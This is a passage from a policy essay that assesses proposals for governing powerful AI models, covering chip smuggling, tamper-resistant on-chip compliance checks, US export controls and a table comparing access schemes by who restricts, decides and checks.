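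His best evidence of evasion comes from chip smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The smugglers falsified shipping papers to hide where the chips were going. If each chip cost $30,000, a plausible price, the network smuggled more than 5,000 chips, enough for a serious AI project.

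But the case shows only that some people evaded the controls, not how many others gave up, paid more or made do with worse chips, and the authorities did eventually catch this network. It also concerns chips, whereas Gomes's main argument is about models. For everyday evasion, he cites a Gartner survey in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders said they knew or suspected that employees at their organisations were using forbidden AI tools. The survey is good evidence that office workers ignore inconvenient rules, but much weaker evidence about terrorists or governments.

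Restriction can still be the better choice even if it causes some displacement. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model. If a ban leaves 200 of them using it secretly, 200 go unwatched. If the government instead allows monitored access and the monitoring misses 40 per cent, 400 go unwatched. The ban is worse only if more people would evade it than the monitoring would miss. A ban also burdens everyone with an honest use for the model, and Gomes's argument is stronger on that point.

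An ordinary open-weight model is not a monitored alternative either, because the authorities cannot see who runs one at home, just as they cannot see who uses a smuggled chip. Gomes recognises this and would put the monitoring in the chips.

### Checks inside the chip

The most ambitious design he discusses, called FlexHEG, would enclose an AI chip in a tamper-resistant casing with a second processor that checked and enforced rules. The processor could confirm that a company had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing power without revealing the model or its data. The rules could be updated, and several governments could jointly control the updates.

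Gomes suggests starting with three rules:

1. Chips would produce a signed record of every training run above a certain size.
2. The most capable models would run only on approved systems, which would prevent unauthorised copying.
3. Chips would report their compliance at regular intervals, and a chip that failed to report would lose some of its abilities without shutting down completely.

An international inspectorate, loosely modelled on the one for nuclear material, would review the records. It would look more closely if a data centre's activity did not match its declared work, if reports went missing or if someone made a credible complaint. A country or company that broke the rules would first have to correct the problem, then lose its certification, and finally face export controls and other penalties from the participating states.

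Gomes says these rules would not limit how people deploy models, but the second rule clearly would. A model that runs only on approved systems and can't be copied freely no longer has open weights in the usual sense. The scheme would keep weaker models open and put the strongest under a kind of structured access, with an international body controlling access instead of the company. That might be a good arrangement, but it would still restrict the strongest models.

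The comparison with nuclear inspection also fits chips better than it fits models. Inspectors can count chips much as they weigh plutonium, because a chip sent to one country is missing from another, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place.

### Old chips and reluctant governments

Existing chips are a large obstacle because FlexHEG would mostly need new hardware, and the old hardware would keep working for years. Gomes compares the transition to phasing out leaded petrol, which also took time but was still worth doing. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the checks, only an eighth of that power would lack them after three years.

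That would be impressive coverage for the largest training runs, which use enormous numbers of chips in one place, and chip checks could influence what developers train next. They would help much less with models people have already downloaded, because small models can run at home on ordinary computers and the unchecked eighth would equal all the computing power the world had at the start.

The technology is not ready either. Most of today's secure computing systems run on general-purpose processors, and in tests with DeepSeek's models, AI processors were on average 12 times as fast. Gomes accepts that checking very large training runs without exposing company secrets is still a research problem.

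A few firms dominate the supply of advanced chips, chiefly Nvidia as designer and TSMC as manufacturer, so governments would need to persuade only a few companies, but they would also need to persuade one another. A country may not want chips in its data centres that foreigners can slow down, and Gomes cites the researcher Lennart Heim's warning that even allies might avoid them. The United States could make the chips more attractive by relaxing export rules for manufacturers that install the checks, as Gomes proposes. China makes its own AI chips and could still decline.

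Gomes takes seriously the danger that a government could use the same controls to violate civil liberties by watching legitimate research, crippling a company it disliked or denying computing power to its opponents. He wants any enforcement action to require cryptographic signatures from several parties. He also wants permanent records that independent auditors can inspect, rules that expire unless governments renew them, and formal seats for civil society groups.

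Watching data centres would be much less intrusive than Bostrom's plan to watch everyone. But each safeguard makes the system slower as well as safer. If both Washington and Beijing had to sign before anyone could act, neither could easily abuse the system, but either could block action against its own companies. Gomes's proposal would probably work better for keeping trustworthy records than for stopping a great power that had decided to cheat.

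### Where export controls still bite

Governments already control AI hardware more crudely, by deciding who may buy it. Khawam argues that whether such controls help depends on which stage of the supply chain they target. Controls on the early stages seem to work best. Just Security argues that controls still impose costs and delays when they cover the equipment for making advanced chips, which few companies can supply. Controls on finished chips are evaded more often, and controls on rented computing power depend on knowing what a customer is doing in a distant data centre.

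American regulators acknowledged this in January 2025. The Biden administration's rule covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations but, as Heim explained in a Lawfare podcast, left out weights that were already public. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. Controlling closed weights at least makes sense in principle, because a company can guard a file that only it has.

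Controlling the use of an online model is harder. A second article in Just Security points out that export rules suit a known seller who sends a fixed piece of information to a known buyer. An AI service produces new text on demand for customers worldwide, some of whom may be anonymous. Anthropic could comply with the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only by cutting off everyone.

The order also gave foreign customers a good reason to want a competitor's model. The next day, according to Lawfare, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that any business could download and run without worrying about borders. Z.AI must have trained the model well before the order, so the order did not cause its release. This case fits Gomes's argument better than the smuggling case does, because legitimate customers who had been using a model its developer could monitor now had a reason to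 switch to one that it couldn't.

Export controls look most useful before training, when a developer still needs scarce chips. Even then, they cannot restrict hacking models without also restricting medical models, because both use the same chips.

### Comparing the schemes

The table covers the schemes as their designers describe them, except that export controls refers to current American practice.

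| Scheme | What it restricts | Who gets in | Who decides | Who can check | Can anyone undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tiers in *Beyond the Binary*** | Models above a safety threshold | Everyone for most models, vetted researchers for some | Developers, under standards from public institutes | Public institutes and outside specialists | In a sandbox, but not after a download |
| **DeepSeek's levels** | Downloads of its strongest models | Everyone, if DeepSeek approves | DeepSeek | DeepSeek before release, anyone after it | Online, but not after a download |
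| **Structured access** | Particular abilities | The public for most uses, approved customers for the rest | The company, sometimes under government pressure | Mostly people the company invites | Usually, within hours |
| **Filtered training data** | Specialised knowledge | Everyone | The developer | Anyone with the weights | Only if the developer removed too much |
| **Gomes's chip checks** | Large training runs and copying of the strongest models | Users of approved systems | Several governments together | Inspectors, auditors and civil society | Partly, for chips that have the checks |
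| **US export controls** | Chips, equipment and some services | Buyers whom the government allows | The US government | Courts and Congress, often after the fact | The government can change a rule, but not recall weights |

Only the schemes in *Beyond the Binary* and Gomes would give people outside a single company or government a regular part in decisions, and both are still proposals. The schemes already in use mostly restrict what people can do and leave control with whoever had it before. Filtering comes closest to an exception, because anyone can check the result even though the developer alone chooses what to remove.

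The schemes also work better together than separately. A developer could filter dangerous biology out of the weights it publishes, keep the full model online for vetted scientists, and give software maintainers its best hacking tools several months before anyone else. None of this would require a new treaty or a new kind of chip. To share control as well, DeepSeek could let an outside institute rule on its L3 safety margins, and Anthropic could let one decide appeals from people the company had refused, but both companies would have to accept that some rulings might go against them.
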